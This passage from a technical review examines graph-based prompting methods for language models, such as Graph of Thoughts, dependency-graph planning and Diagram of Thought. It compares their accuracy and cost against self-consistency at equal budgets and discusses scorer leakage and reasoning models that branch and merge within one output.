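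One printed run, with the numbers 10, 9, 2 and 3, shows that the labels can be unreliable. On one branch, the model computes 10 + 2 and 9 + 3, leaving 12 and 12, and goes on to reach 24. On another branch, it does the same two additions in reverse order and labels 12 and 12 a dead end, so the run succeeded only because that position came up twice.

The output averaged 4,680 tokens per puzzle, compared with 7,560 for Graph of Thoughts and 1,860 for a chain of thought. These figures exclude the prompts. At the reported 490 prompt tokens per thought, the 26 calls for a Game of 24 puzzle would add nearly 13,000 tokens.

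Reinforced Graph of Thoughts, by Riesen and von Niederhäusern, deliberately avoids relying on a language model's ability to plan. Its controller never reads the text of a thought. It builds a plan of up to eight layers, each of which applies a single operation, such as "split" or "sort", to everything in the layer before. The controller gets its largest reward for a correct final answer and loses points for a wrong answer or a deeper plan. It also gains points for removing a layer after a failed operation and loses points for removing one after a successful operation.

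Training took 262,144 steps, which would be expensive with real calls to the language model, so the researchers simulated it instead. Each simulated operation succeeds at random, at the rate they had measured for GPT-3.5 on that operation and problem size.

Averaged over five tasks, the trained controllers solved 94% of the problem sizes they had trained on and 75% of all sizes, including larger ones not used in training. They generalized to some extent, because they had learned to add more branches as problems grew. But each controller handles a single task, so a new type of task would need a new controller, and a person would still have to write the operations, prompts and scorers for that task.

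The scores are hard to interpret for two other reasons. The simulation also replaced the model in the evaluation, and it treats every attempt as independent, but real models repeat their mistakes, as GPT-3.5 did in the printed keyword-counting run. The researchers also compared their controllers only with direct prompting, so the experiment doesn't show whether the controllers improve on a hand-made plan.

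### Planning a task as a dependency graph

In many real tasks, people already know the steps, and the difficulty is putting them in order. For a task like this, the model can draw a dependency graph, with an arrow from one step to another if the first has to finish before the second starts. Steps that don't depend on each other can run at the same time.

Suppose preheating an oven takes 10 minutes, mixing dough 10, rolling it 5 and baking 20. Rolling has to follow mixing, and baking has to follow both rolling and preheating. The earliest time at which a step $v$ can finish is its own duration $d(v)$ plus the latest finishing time among the steps it waits for:

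$$f(v) = d(v) + \max_{u \to v} f(u)$$

The dough is ready after 15 minutes and the oven after 10, so baking ends after 15 + 20 = 35 minutes. Doing everything in sequence would take 45 minutes. The 35 minutes is the length of the longest path through the graph.

Lin, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-enhanced Large Language Models in Asynchronous Plan Reasoning*, built a benchmark of about 1,600 such problems, called AsyncHow, mostly from the how-to website wikiHow. Each problem lists the steps, their durations and the order constraints, and asks for the shortest possible total time if there are always enough people and tools. Their method, Plan Like a Graph, either adds a correct graph to the prompt or has the model write the graph before it answers. These are the percentages of correct answers:

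| Model | Direct prompting | Best prompt without a graph | Graph supplied | Model writes the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13.0 | 65.7 | 73.0 | 77.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.9 | 24.8 | 29.0 | 35.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8 | 14.9 | 16.1 | 14.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.9 | 7.6 | 10.1 | 6.9 |

Most of GPT-4's improvement came from worked examples with a chain of thought, and the graph added another 12 points. Both GPT models did better with their own graph than with a correct one supplied in the prompt. Lin and colleagues suggest the supplied graph was easy to overlook because it sat in the middle of the prompt, while the model's own graph came right before the answer. The weaker models did better with the supplied graph, presumably because their own graphs were poor.

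GPT-4 also made errors on easy problems. It sometimes ran only some of the independent steps in parallel, and it once converted 3 weeks and 1 hour into 5,041 hours, which is 30 weeks and 1 hour. Accuracy fell steeply as the graphs grew, with or without the method.

Current models no longer need a graph prompt on problems of this size. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, tested four models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, on 320 of these problems. With plain prompts the models averaged 94.4%. The researchers then wrote 600 new problems with 5 to 100 steps, and compared direct answers with a division of labor in which the model only translates the problem into a list of steps, durations and constraints, and a scheduling program called CP-SAT finds the best plan:

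| Problems | Model plans directly | Model translates, program plans |
|---|---|---|
| AsyncHow | 94.4% | 97.5% |
| New problems with 100 steps | 5% | 83% |
| All new problems, average | 39.3% | 94.2% |

The models extracted the graph from the text almost perfectly, with over 99% of the arrows correct, but couldn't reliably compute with it. In 39% of the direct plans, even the number of steps was wrong. Having the model extract the structure and a program do the computation also worked on logic problems, where a theorem prover corrected many of the models' verdicts.

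The format of the translation matters a lot, though, and a failure that looks like bad planning can come from the notation. When the models had to write in PDDL2.1, a formal planning language, they captured only about 10% of the arrows, because the language spreads each one over several statements that have to agree. In a separate test, the models listed steps, durations and arrows in a simple format and a program converted the list into PDDL2.1, which raised accuracy from 0.1% to 79.3%.

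### Running the plan, and the dependencies it misses

In AsyncHow, the model only has to give a number, and nobody carries out the steps. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates writing a plan from dispatching its steps, which means starting each step when everything it needs is ready. It classifies AFlow as a system where the model writes the workflow, and LLMCompiler as one where software does the dispatching. *GAP* (2025) combines the two for web searches, calculations and code. The model splits a question into sub-tasks, with arrows showing which depend on which, and software runs the independent ones in parallel.

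In such a system, if the model overlooks a dependency and leaves out an arrow, the software may start a step before its input exists. *GAP* defines two sub-tasks as independent if no arrow joins them, but strictly they are independent only if no path does. When A feeds B and B feeds C, C has to wait for A even if there is no arrow from A to C.

The problems in AsyncHow state their dependencies, but in everyday tasks a model has to find them. Lin and colleagues used GPT-4 to do this when they built part of the benchmark, and compared its arrows with human annotations. On the test set, GPT-4 found 85.8% of the arrows and people found 88.9%. If a plan has six arrows and each is found independently at these rates, GPT-4 finds all six only about 40% of the time, and people 49%. Since people miss arrows too, some of the "missing" ones must be cases where reasonable people disagree, but a plan can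 still easily lack an arrow that it needs.

Agents that act on their plans also fail for simpler reasons. In *Robotouille* (2025), a simulated kitchen, agents succeeded 16% of the time when they prioritized steps that could run in the background, and 6% when they didn't. The gap may come from better planning or just from easier tasks. The 2026 models scored 0% in this simulator when planning directly, but Zhang, Yin and colleagues traced many of the failures to its low-level bookkeeping, so the result is weak evidence about planning.

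A correct graph can also go out of date. Liu and colleagues give the example of a saved plan to notify a facility's operator that still names the old operator after a new one has taken over. Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested this with cooking tasks in which new orders or constraints arrive during the work. When the models rewrote the whole specification after each change, the scheduling program found a correct plan 46.1% of the time, compared with 23.9% for direct planning. When the models updated only the constraints that had changed, with completed and running steps held fixed, accuracy rose to 84.5%. The agent in *Atomic Task Graph* (2026) similarly uses the arrows to find the smallest part of the graph that a failure affects, repairs that part and keeps the verified results from the rest.

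## Do the gains survive when every method gets the same budget?

Even without a graph, a model that answers a question eight times and returns its most common answer will usually beat the same model answering once. Beating a single reply is therefore a weak test of a graph method. A stronger test compares it with a simpler method given the same budget.

With GPT-3.5, Graph of Thoughts sorted lists of 128 numbers with fewer errors than a tree search that cost three times as much, so its advantage there did not come from a larger budget. The evidence on other tasks is thinner. Two studies compared multi-call methods at equal budgets, mostly on mathematics, and found that most of the gains disappeared. Neither tested a method that splits a problem into parts and merges the results.

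### What a budget can count

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, measure budgets in calls, tokens and money. If $n_I$ is the number of input tokens and $n_O$ the number of output tokens, the total is $n_I + n_O$ and the price is

$$c = \alpha_1 n_I + \alpha_2 n_O,$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the provider's prices per token. In August 2023, GPT-4 cost 3 cents per thousand input tokens and 6 cents per thousand output tokens.

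Requesting several replies to the same prompt at once means paying for the input only once. This saves money in graph plans, which repeat many prompts. The plan for sorting 32 numbers has 31 calls but only five different prompts. If each prompt had 500 tokens and each reply 100, 31 separate calls would cost 65 cents at those GPT-4 prices, while requesting the repeats together would cost 26 cents.

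Waiting time is a fourth measure, and it depends on how many calls have to run one after another. The measures can disagree about the same pair of methods. These are the figures for sorting 128 numbers with GPT-3.5, as Fricke and colleagues ran it. The first two rows follow from their settings, assuming that every reply has the right length:

| Measure, per list | Graph of Thoughts | Tree of Thoughts |
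|---|---|---|
| Calls | 112 | 100 |
| Numbers written | 4,736 | 12,800 |
| Price | 5.0 cents | 15.9 cents |
| Time, calls in sequence | 259 seconds | 452 seconds |
| Time, independent calls in parallel | 30 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Average errors | 12.7 | 18.4 |

The graph plan makes more calls than the tree but costs less than a third as much, because most of its calls produce short lists. Giving both methods the same number of calls would have let the tree use far more text.

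Search steps are an even looser measure. On the Game of 24, Cumulative Reasoning visited about 12 to 15 states per puzzle and Tree of Thoughts about 62, but the amount of text per state varies. In Tree of Thoughts, one call proposes a whole list of next steps, and three more calls label each step. In Cumulative Reasoning, a round takes one call to propose a step and up to two to check it. If the count covers only accepted states, a round that ends in a rejection uses tokens without adding to the count. Fewer states probably mean fewer tokens here, but the count alone isn't enough to work out how many fewer.

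### What the original papers held equal

Besta and colleagues matched costs only between Graph of Thoughts and the tree searches, so its large leads over direct prompting and chain of thought come from comparing many model calls with one.

The comparison lacks a baseline that uses the graph plan's whole budget on direct attempts at the full list and keeps the best one. The sorting tree starts this way but uses most of its calls on repairs, 80 out of 100 in Fricke and colleagues' version. In the printed run of the graph plan, eight of ten repairs made the list worse. A hundred fresh attempts might have done better than the tree, but they would have to do much better to match the graph plan.

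Other graph methods were compared with weaker baselines. Pandey and colleagues allowed Adaptive Graph of Thoughts up to 91 answers per question and compared it with single replies and a guided dialogue. Their science questions were multiple-choice, so they could easily have added a baseline that votes over several chains of thought. On the MATH benchmark, Zhang and colleagues mainly compared Cumulative Reasoning with a single chain of thought.

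Saha and colleagues matched the number of samples when they tested Branch-Solve-Merge as a judge of writing, and self-consistency gained nine points, compared with 12 for Branch-Solve-Merge. In their story task, picking the best of several whole stories achieved more than half of the method's gain without splitting the task.

### When retrying is enough

At the tree's average price of 0.16 cents per reply, the 5.0 cents for one graph run would buy about 31 attempts at the whole list of 128 numbers. Whether 31 attempts are enough depends on how often a single one succeeds. If each succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ is right is $1 - (1-p)^n$:

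| One attempt succeeds | At least one of 31 succeeds | Attempts needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 80% | about 31 |
| 1% of the time | 27% | about 160 |
| 0.1% of the time | 3% | about 1,610 |

Splitting helps most in the last row. Suppose an attempt at the whole list succeeds only 0.1% of the time because it must get eight equally hard pieces right. An attempt at one piece then succeeds 42% of the time ($0.42^8 \approx 0.001$). A reply for one piece is an eighth as long, so ten attempts at every piece use about a third of the output tokens of 31 whole-list attempts, leaving two-thirds of the output budget for merging. The chance of at least one correct attempt at every piece is 97%.

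The merges then decide the outcome. Splitting beats retrying if the chance that all the merges succeed is higher than the chance that retrying succeeds. In the table's last row, the merges need to work only slightly more than 3% of the time. In the first row they need to work more than 80% of the time, and many merges in the sorting runs weren't that reliable. (The calculation ignores the prompts, which make small pieces more expensive than their share of the output.)

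All of this requires a way to recognize a correct attempt. Without a scorer, the program has to vote, and voting needs a much higher success rate. Wang, Jain and colleagues model the simplest case, in which each sample is either right or wrong and the majority wins. With 31 samples, the majority is right about 87% of the time if the model is right 60% of the time, but only about 13% of the time if the model is right 40% of the time. In the second case, adding samples lowers accuracy further. They also found that accuracy fell with more samples on a subset of real questions where the correct answer wasn't the most common one.

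When there are many possible answers, the correct one can win with much less than half of the votes if the wrong ones all differ. But sorting attempts can repeat the same mistake. In the printed run, four of the five attempts at each half gave the same wrong list. At a 5% success rate, 31 attempts contain one or two correct lists on average, so a wrong list that appears three times will usually win.

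### Scorers that know the answer

Graph of Thoughts relies heavily on keeping the best of several attempts, so the information available to its scorers matters. Besta and colleagues define a different error score for each of the three list and counting tasks.

The sorting score needs only the input and the output. In the example in Besta and colleagues' public code, one operation scores a list with an error-counting function, and a separate operation checks the final result against the correct answer. The starting state contains the list to sort but no solution.

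For set intersection, the score of an output $C$ is

$$|C \setminus (A \cap B)| + |(A \cap B) \setminus C| + X_d,$$

where $X_d$ is the number of duplicates. The formula contains $A \cap B$, which is the answer. The keyword-counting score adds up the differences between the model's count for each country and the correct count, so it contains the answer as well. A program that can compute either score has no need for the model.

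The sorting score also nearly contains the answer, since its digit counts determine the sorted list, but it can be used to reject a bad output without a separate solution to the problem.

If the scorer has access to the correct answer, the program keeps a correct attempt whenever there is one. The result therefore shows how often at least one attempt was correct, which can be much higher than how often a user would get a correct answer. On the Game of 24, the chains often included a correct one, but it rarely won the vote.

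This inflates the lead over direct prompting and chain of thought, which got one attempt and so had nothing to select from. It doesn't change how graph and tree rank against each other, because both keep their best attempts. Splitting a problem can also help without such a scorer, since Zebaze and colleagues' Tree of Problems beat Graph of Thoughts on set intersection without scoring or selecting anything.

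The first thing to find out about a real task is whether its answers can be checked with little compute. Tests can check code, arithmetic can check a Game of 24 expression, and a proof checker can check a formal proof. A fair comparison gives the simple baseline the same check. No such check exists for merged contracts or answers to history questions, so a model usually scores them.

GPT-4 was a poor substitute when Wang, Jain and colleagues had it judge answers as right or wrong:

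| Benchmark | Right answers judged correctly | Wrong answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school math | 99.2% | 15.6% |
| MATH, competition math | 91.1% | 46.1% |
| TheoremQA, university math | 94.5% | 23.2% |
| HotpotQA, questions needing several facts | 99.4% | 2.9% |
| CSQA, common sense | 98.7% | 6.0% |

GPT-4 approved nearly all the answers it judged. On MATH, the overall accuracy of its judgments implies that about 55% of all the answers were right. Among those it approved, about 67% were right, which is a real improvement. On GSM8K, the same calculation gives a rise from about 93% to 94%.

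Reflexion, in which the model reflects on a failed answer and tries again, depends on this judgment even more. It beat self-consistency by a wide margin when Wang, Jain and colleagues gave it an oracle, a signal of whether each answer is correct, but did worse than self-consistency when GPT-4 judged the answers. Much of the advantage of such a loop can come from the oracle, and the same could be true of any graph plan whose scorer has access to the correct answer.

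### The 2024 comparison

*Reasoning in Token Economies* compared seven strategies on 100 questions from each of five question-answering benchmarks. Each strategy could use up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. This allowed 20 samples for self-consistency, or 10 answers and 9 reflections for Reflexion. It also allowed a debate in which six copies of the model answered, read one another's solutions and revised their own over three rounds, using 18 calls.

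With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, self-consistency usually matched or beat Reflexion, debate and the other strategies at equal budgets. The exception was HotpotQA, where self-consistency did about as well as Reflexion and debate but worse than a combination of planning and voting.

The debate shows how a method can waste extra calls. Its first six calls are identical to self-consistency. After that, each copy of the model receives the others' answers, and the answers become less varied with every round. A wrong answer can spread this way, and a vote adds little once the copies agree. Each round also uses more tokens than the last, because every copy has to process the growing conversation.

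Tree of Thoughts did better on the Game of 24, but only with a strong model. With GPT-4, it beat all the baselines by a wide margin, and larger budgets didn't close the gap because the other methods stopped improving early. With GPT-3.5, it did considerably worse than self-consistency.

Most of the tree's money went to judging steps. These are the costs of running 100 puzzles with different models proposing and judging the steps:

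| Proposer | Judge | Puzzles solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 76% | $159.87 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 72% | $33.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 38% | not stated |

With the better judge, the search solved four more puzzles for an extra $126, or about $32 per additional puzzle. Accuracy fell steeply with a random judge, so the search needs a judge that is better than random, but not the most expensive one.

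The study's main weakness is its statistics. It reports no error bars, and with 100 questions per benchmark, many of the gaps between methods could be due to chance.

### Sampling more against reflecting more

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, repeated the comparison with confidence intervals and a closer match between budgets. The study used three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Besides a plain chain of thought, it tested these methods:

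- **Plan-and-Solve** writes a plan and then the solution, in one call.
- **Self-Refine** criticizes and rewrites an answer three times, in seven calls.
- **Reflexion** retries up to three times, but only when the model judges its own answer wrong.
- **Forced Reflexion**, Mirzaei's own variant, always carries out the three retries.
- **Best-of-8** samples eight solutions and has the model pick one.
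- **Debate** has three copies of the model revise their answers over two rounds and then vote, in nine calls.

The baseline was self-consistency with the same number of tokens. For each question, Mirzaei generated 16 chains and repeatedly drew smaller sets from them to measure how accuracy rises with the number of samples. The 1.5B model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 70.1% with one chain (297 output tokens) to 80.9% with 16 (4,749 tokens). If a method used 2,539 tokens, Mirzaei compared it with self-consistency's accuracy at 2,539 tokens, interpolating linearly between neighboring sample sizes.

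All seven methods were tested on the smaller models and four on the largest, using both benchmarks, which makes 36 comparisons with self-consistency. No method was significantly better than self-consistency, ten results were significantly worse, and the other 26 differences were not statistically significant. These results are corrected for the number of methods tested on each model and benchmark. A stricter correction across all 36 comparisons leaves two significant results, both worse than self-consistency.

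The table shows how much the choice of baseline matters, in percentages of correct answers:

| Model and benchmark | Method | One chain of thought | The method | Self-consistency, same output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | Debate | 72.0 | 74.0 | 79.2 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | Debate | 61.3 | 64.0 | 66.4 |
| 7B, GSM8K | Best-of-8 | 88.7 | 90.7 | 93.2 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | Best-of-8 | 66.7 | 71.3 | 73.7 |
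| 7B, MATH-500 | Self-Refine | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | Forced Reflexion | 66.7 | 63.3 | 73.5 |

In the first four rows, the method beats a single chain but trails self-consistency. A paper that compared it only with a single chain would present each of these results as a gain. None of the four deficits against self-consistency is significant on its own, but those in the last two rows are.

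Best-of-8 also allows a test of selection by itself. Mirzaei took the same eight solutions and counted the most common answer instead of having the model choose:

| Model | Benchmark | Model picks | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5B | MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3B | GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 3B | MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B | GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% |
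| 7B | MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% |

The gap nearly closes at 7B because the larger model mostly agrees with the vote, not because it is a better judge. When the two disagreed and one of them was right, it was the 7B model only 20% of the time on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. These percentages rest on very few questions, and a much larger model might choose better. Part of the smallest model's trouble was a bias toward the first solution, which it picked about three-quarters of the time.

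Counting only output tokens favors methods that reread a lot of text. In Best-of-8, the last call reads all eight solutions, so the method reads 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token it writes, while self-consistency reads 0.22 to 0.37. When Mirzaei counted input tokens too, the deficit of Best-of-8 with the 3B model on MATH-500 grew from 14.1 to 16.8 points. A merge has the same problem, because it has to read every part it combines. Self-consistency also has an advantage in waiting time, since all its chains can run in parallel while each revision has to wait for the one before.

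On the smallest model, Reflexion never retried, because the model rated every first answer correct. Its respectable scores were therefore those of a single chain of thought. A graph method that decides when to branch could likewise end up running a single chain, so its developers should report how often it branches.

With 150 questions, the experiment can usually detect only differences of at least five or six points, and it tested only small models. Every question has a short answer that a program can compare. Voting requires such answers, so it would not work on essays or contracts.

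A cap of 1,024 tokens per reply also cut off some long solutions, which hurt single attempts more than votes. When Mirzaei kept only the questions that every method had finished, Best-of-8 with the 7B model on MATH-500 went from 2.4 points below self-consistency to 2.7 above, a statistically significant lead. These questions were easier, so neither comparison is clearly the right one.

### Does this tell us anything about merging?

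Neither study tested Graph of Thoughts, Cumulative Reasoning or Branch-Solve-Merge. Mirzaei mentions Graph of Thoughts only as related work. The closest method in either study is debate, in which a copy of the model merges several solutions by reading them and writing a new one. In Mirzaei's four comparisons, debate scored 2.3 to 5.6 points below self-consistency, though none of the gaps was significant after correction.

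Debate merges several complete attempts at the same question. Graph of Thoughts also does this when its contract plan fuses three drafts, and in the printed run all five fused versions scored lower than the best draft. We can't infer much about merging sorted halves from the results on debate, because each half solves a different part of the problem, so a vote between them is impossible.

The studies weaken some of the claims about mathematics. Cumulative Reasoning without code beat a single chain of thought on MATH by 5.4 points with GPT-4. In Mirzaei's tests on MATH-500, voting over 16 samples instead of using one raised accuracy by 11.7 points on the 1.5B model, 13.6 on the 3B model and 6.5 on the 7B model. GPT-4 might have gained less from voting, and Cumulative Reasoning might have used fewer tokens than 16 chains. But repeated sampling alone can produce a lead of 5.4 points over one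 chain.

### Faster runs and lucky settings

Fricke and colleagues point out that comparisons can also be unfair because most prompting methods have many settings that nobody has tuned carefully, so one method may beat another "simply due to lucky parameter choices". They re-implemented Tree of Thoughts and Graph of Thoughts in their software, Framework of Thoughts, and then tuned both.

The software also runs independent calls in parallel, which made sorting 128 numbers with Graph of Thoughts more than eight times faster and cut the time for Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24 from 782 to 31 seconds per puzzle. The price stays the same because the model still writes the same text. These times include only the calls on the longest path, so they assume the provider can handle all the parallel calls at once.

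Caching, which stores replies and reuses them when the same call comes up again, cut the cost of the Game of 24 from 29.6 to 16.1 cents per puzzle. Different branches and puzzles often reach the same numbers in that game. Caching didn't change the cost of sorting, where the same list hardly ever comes up twice. Part of the saving on the Game of 24 comes from replies to earlier puzzles, so someone solving only one puzzle would save less.

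For tuning, the researchers used separate training problems and let an optimizer search for better settings, on the condition that the price per problem didn't rise. For merging documents, it rewrote a prompt instead. They measured the results on new problems:

| Method and task | Score before tuning | Score after tuning | Price per problem | Cost of tuning, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts, Game of 24 | 63% solved | 66% solved | 29.6 to 25.2 cents | $154 |
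| Tree of Thoughts, sorting 128 numbers | 18.4 errors | 18.2 errors | 15.9 to 15.8 cents | $46 |
| Graph of Thoughts, sorting 128 numbers | 12.7 errors | 12.1 errors | 5.0 to 4.9 cents | $12 |
| Graph of Thoughts, merging documents | 8.4 out of 10 | 8.8 out of 10 | 6.9 to 5.9 cents | $36 |

Without caching, the tuning would have cost $1,224 for the Game of 24 and $136 for the graph's sorting plan, which may explain why few papers do it.

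The changes are small. Solving three more puzzles out of 100 could easily be luck, and a model scored the merged documents. On sorting, tuning barely changed either method's results, so Graph of Thoughts' lead over Tree of Thoughts doesn't seem to come from a lucky choice of settings. However, the optimizer chose six rounds of repair for the tree, the most allowed, so a wider search might have found something better. It also kept the original price limits, which were three times as high for the tree as for the graph. An equal limit would probably have widened the gap.

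The warning about settings applies even more to comparisons between papers. With GPT-4o, Tree of Thoughts solved 63% of the Game of 24 puzzles in Fricke and colleagues' version, 70.5% in Gao and colleagues' and 88% in *MDToC*. The papers may not have used the same puzzles, and their prompts and settings differ. In the last two, the graph method beat the tree by about two points, far less than the tree's own score varied between papers.

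## Can branching and merging be trained into the model instead of prompted?

Researchers designed Tree of Thoughts and Graph of Thoughts for models that wrote one fairly short line of reasoning and then answered. Reasoning models, trained to write long reasoning before they answer, already try an approach, abandon it, return to an earlier point and combine results within a single output. An outside program that branches and merges their steps may therefore add less, and it may be possible to train a model to branch and merge on purpose.

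### The search inside a long output

*What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) introduces a tool that turns the long outputs of models such as DeepSeek-R1 into trees. The shape of the trees depends on the task. In one output on a programming problem, the model started many separate lines of thought without exploring or checking them further. On another benchmark, the trees were small and hardly branched.

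This internal search can fail in the same ways as an external one. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) includes a competition problem on which R1 took a wrong path and never recovered, and a long multiplication that it solved correctly but then failed to verify.

Researchers can also train a model to search. They run an ordinary search program, write out its steps (including the dead ends) as text, and train the model on that text. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) gives Stream of Search as an example.

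Whether this beats independent attempts depends on the problem. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) found that, at a fixed compute budget, backtracking within one output did worse than independent samples on CountDown, a number puzzle similar to the Game of 24, but better on Sudoku. Training on fixed search traces can lock a model into a bad strategy, which is one reason for the poor CountDown result. Reinforcement learning considerably improved the models that could backtrack, while the others had small and mixed gains.

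Reasoning models also make it harder to measure what a prompt contributes. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open models to show no working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. A chain of thought improved the most accurate of the 36 models they tested by 2.7 points over its answers when asked to reply directly, and by 16.0 points over its answers when forced to. Users can no longer switch off reasoning in flagship models, so a "direct prompting" baseline on one of them is already a long chain of thought.

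### Graph prompts on reasoning models

The most direct test uses Atom of Thoughts, a method that Teng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Atom of Thoughts for Markov LLM Test-Time Scaling*, built around a directed acyclic graph (DAG). Suppose the question is how old a film's director was when the film came out. The model splits it into sub-questions and marks which depend on which:

- Who directed the film? (independent)
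- When did it come out? (independent)
- When was the director born? (depends on the first)

It then "contracts" the graph. The answers to the independent sub-questions become given facts, and the model combines the remaining sub-questions into a new question with the same answer as the original, such as how old a certain person was in 1994. The next round starts from that question, without the earlier reasoning. The length of the longest path in the first graph limits the number of rounds, and the program can stop earlier if the answers disagree.

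Teng and colleagues tested the method on questions that require several facts, using OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 100:

| Model and prompt | HotpotQA | LongBench, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, chain of thought | 70.0 | 56.0 |
| o3-mini, chain of thought | 77.2 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, Atom of Thoughts | 80.6 | 60.5 |
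| o3-mini, Atom of Thoughts | 81.4 | 63.3 |

With the graph, o3-mini gained 4.2 and 8.0 points, although the second gain was measured on only 100 questions. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o mini gained 13.4 points over its own chain of thought, about three times as much as o3-mini, and the two models scored within a point of each other when both used the graph. This suggests that the method mostly supplies something a reasoning model already has. The comparison doesn't include a vote over several o3-mini answers, the baseline that eliminated many of the gains in the equal-budget studies.

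The dependency arrows may not matter much. On MATH, GPT-4o mini scored 83.6% with the full method, 82.9% without the decomposition, and 82.7% with the decomposition but without the graph structure. The researchers conclude that imperfect guidance about structure can be worse than none. They also acknowledge that the first graph often fails to identify independent sub-questions or adds unnecessary dependencies. The method can't detect these errors, so they can compound from round to round.

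An elaborate prompt can lose its advantage when the model improves. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), a prompt with many constraints beat a plain chain of thought by four points on 100 grade-school problems with GPT-4o, but the plain chain of thought did better with GPT-5. The prompt wasn't a graph, so this is only indirect evidence about graph methods.

*StyleBench* (2025) tests structured prompts, including a tree prompt, on GPT-OSS 120B, an open reasoning model. In its case study of one Game of 24 puzzle (2, 2, 7, 10), the model found a solution with only one of five prompts and gave no answer with the chain-of-thought or tree prompt. One puzzle is very little evidence, and the scoring is faulty because it counts "no solution" as correct for several models, although the case study lists a solution, (10 / 2 + 7) × 2.

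It is also hard for an outside program to search through these models' reasoning step by step. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026) explains that the models tend to sketch the whole argument in an unstructured preamble, which leaves no clear steps for a program to score. The paper instead applies its search to older, smaller models that don't write such a preamble. On its commonsense problems, this substantially outperformed self-consistency with GPT-OSS 120B.

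Programs that work with whole attempts avoid this difficulty. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) tests this on competitive programming with a model that has already learned to write long reasoning. In each thread, the model solves a problem, then verifies and refines its solution for 16 rounds. Accuracy levelled off at about 55% with a single thread and reached about 61% with 16 threads, using 7.6 million tokens. The program ranks the threads by a verification score and doesn't merge them, so the extra structure that still helped this reasoning model was repair and selection.

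Branching partway through an output can take less text than starting each attempt from scratch. In *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), the model first writes one complete line of reasoning. A program then finds points where the model was unsure of the next token and samples new continuations from there. On three reasoning models, this matched a vote over independent attempts with 7–30% fewer tokens and 38–57% less running time. Later branching points often led to better continuations than earlier ones, which is evidence against always branching at the start.

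### Diagram of Thought: three roles in one output

Cumulative Reasoning calls the model separately for its proposer, verifier and reporter. *On the Diagram of Thought* (Zhang, Yuan and Yao, 2024), a later paper by three of the same researchers, puts similar roles into a single output. The model writes a special token to switch between proposer, critic and summarizer, and adds short records that give each step's number and the earlier steps it uses. Since a step can only use lower-numbered steps, the steps always form a directed acyclic graph (DAG).

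In the paper's worked example, the model has to decide whether the point (4, 6) lies in the region where x > 2, y > 5 and x < 10:

1. The proposer states that 4 > 2, and the critic marks the step as validated.
2. The proposer states that 6 > 5, and the critic validates this too.
3. The proposer states that 6 > 0. The critic marks this as invalidated, because it is true but the problem contains no such condition.
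4. The proposer states that 4 < 10, and the critic validates it.
5. The summarizer names the three validated steps as its parents and concludes that the point is inside.

The last step is a merge. No outside program plans the run, but a small program called the validator checks the records as the model writes them and blocks any that break the rules, such as an arrow from a step that doesn't exist. The validator can also call an exact solver for statements in a suitable formal language. An invalidated step stays in the text, where the model can still read it, unlike a rejected step in Cumulative Reasoning.

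The mathematical treatment uses topos theory, a part of category theory, but its main case needs only sets. Let $S$ be the set of all possible situations, and let each validated statement $v$ stand for the subset $P_v$ in which it is true. The summary is then the intersection:

$$\text{Summary} = \bigcap_v P_v$$

Among the whole numbers from 1 to 20, only 6, 12 and 18 satisfy both "even" and "divisible by 3". The order of the statements doesn't matter, repeating one changes nothing, and adding one never widens the result. The result isn't empty if some situation satisfies all the statements. It can be empty even when each statement is possible by itself, since no number is both even and odd.

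All of this assumes an ideal summarizer. Zhang and colleagues write that the model only learns to approximate these computations. The theorems also assume that the critic's marks are meaningful. If the critic validates a false statement, the intersection can exclude the right answer.

Another theorem distinguishes the method from a chain of thought. If neither of two statements implies the other, they can't be arranged in a chain where each step strengthens the one before. As Zhang and colleagues point out, though, a chain can add a later step that states both, so the theorem is about the shape of the reasoning and doesn't show that a graph can reach answers a chain can't.

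The paper proposes fine-tuning a model on traces in this format, with the usual loss for predicting the next token. It reports no benchmark results, so the method is still only a proposal. The paper's other two examples are comparing 9.11 with 9.8 and counting the r's in "strawberry".

### Rewarding the shape of the reasoning

Two papers from January 2026 describe models trained to write graphs. In the first, *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (Liu, Ou and colleagues, 2026), the model gives each step a number, a list of parent steps and one of seven labels: known, generate, aggregate, refine, reflect, reverse (reasoning backward from the goal) or associate (drawing an analogy). An "aggregate" step merges its parent steps and must have at least two.

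The training data came from about 40,300 mathematics problems and 12,000 programming problems. A larger model, Qwen3-Max-Preview, solved them. Qwen3-Max then translated the correct solutions into graphs and checked whether each step fitted its label and its parent steps. Where translation failed, the researchers trained on some of the ordinary solutions instead.

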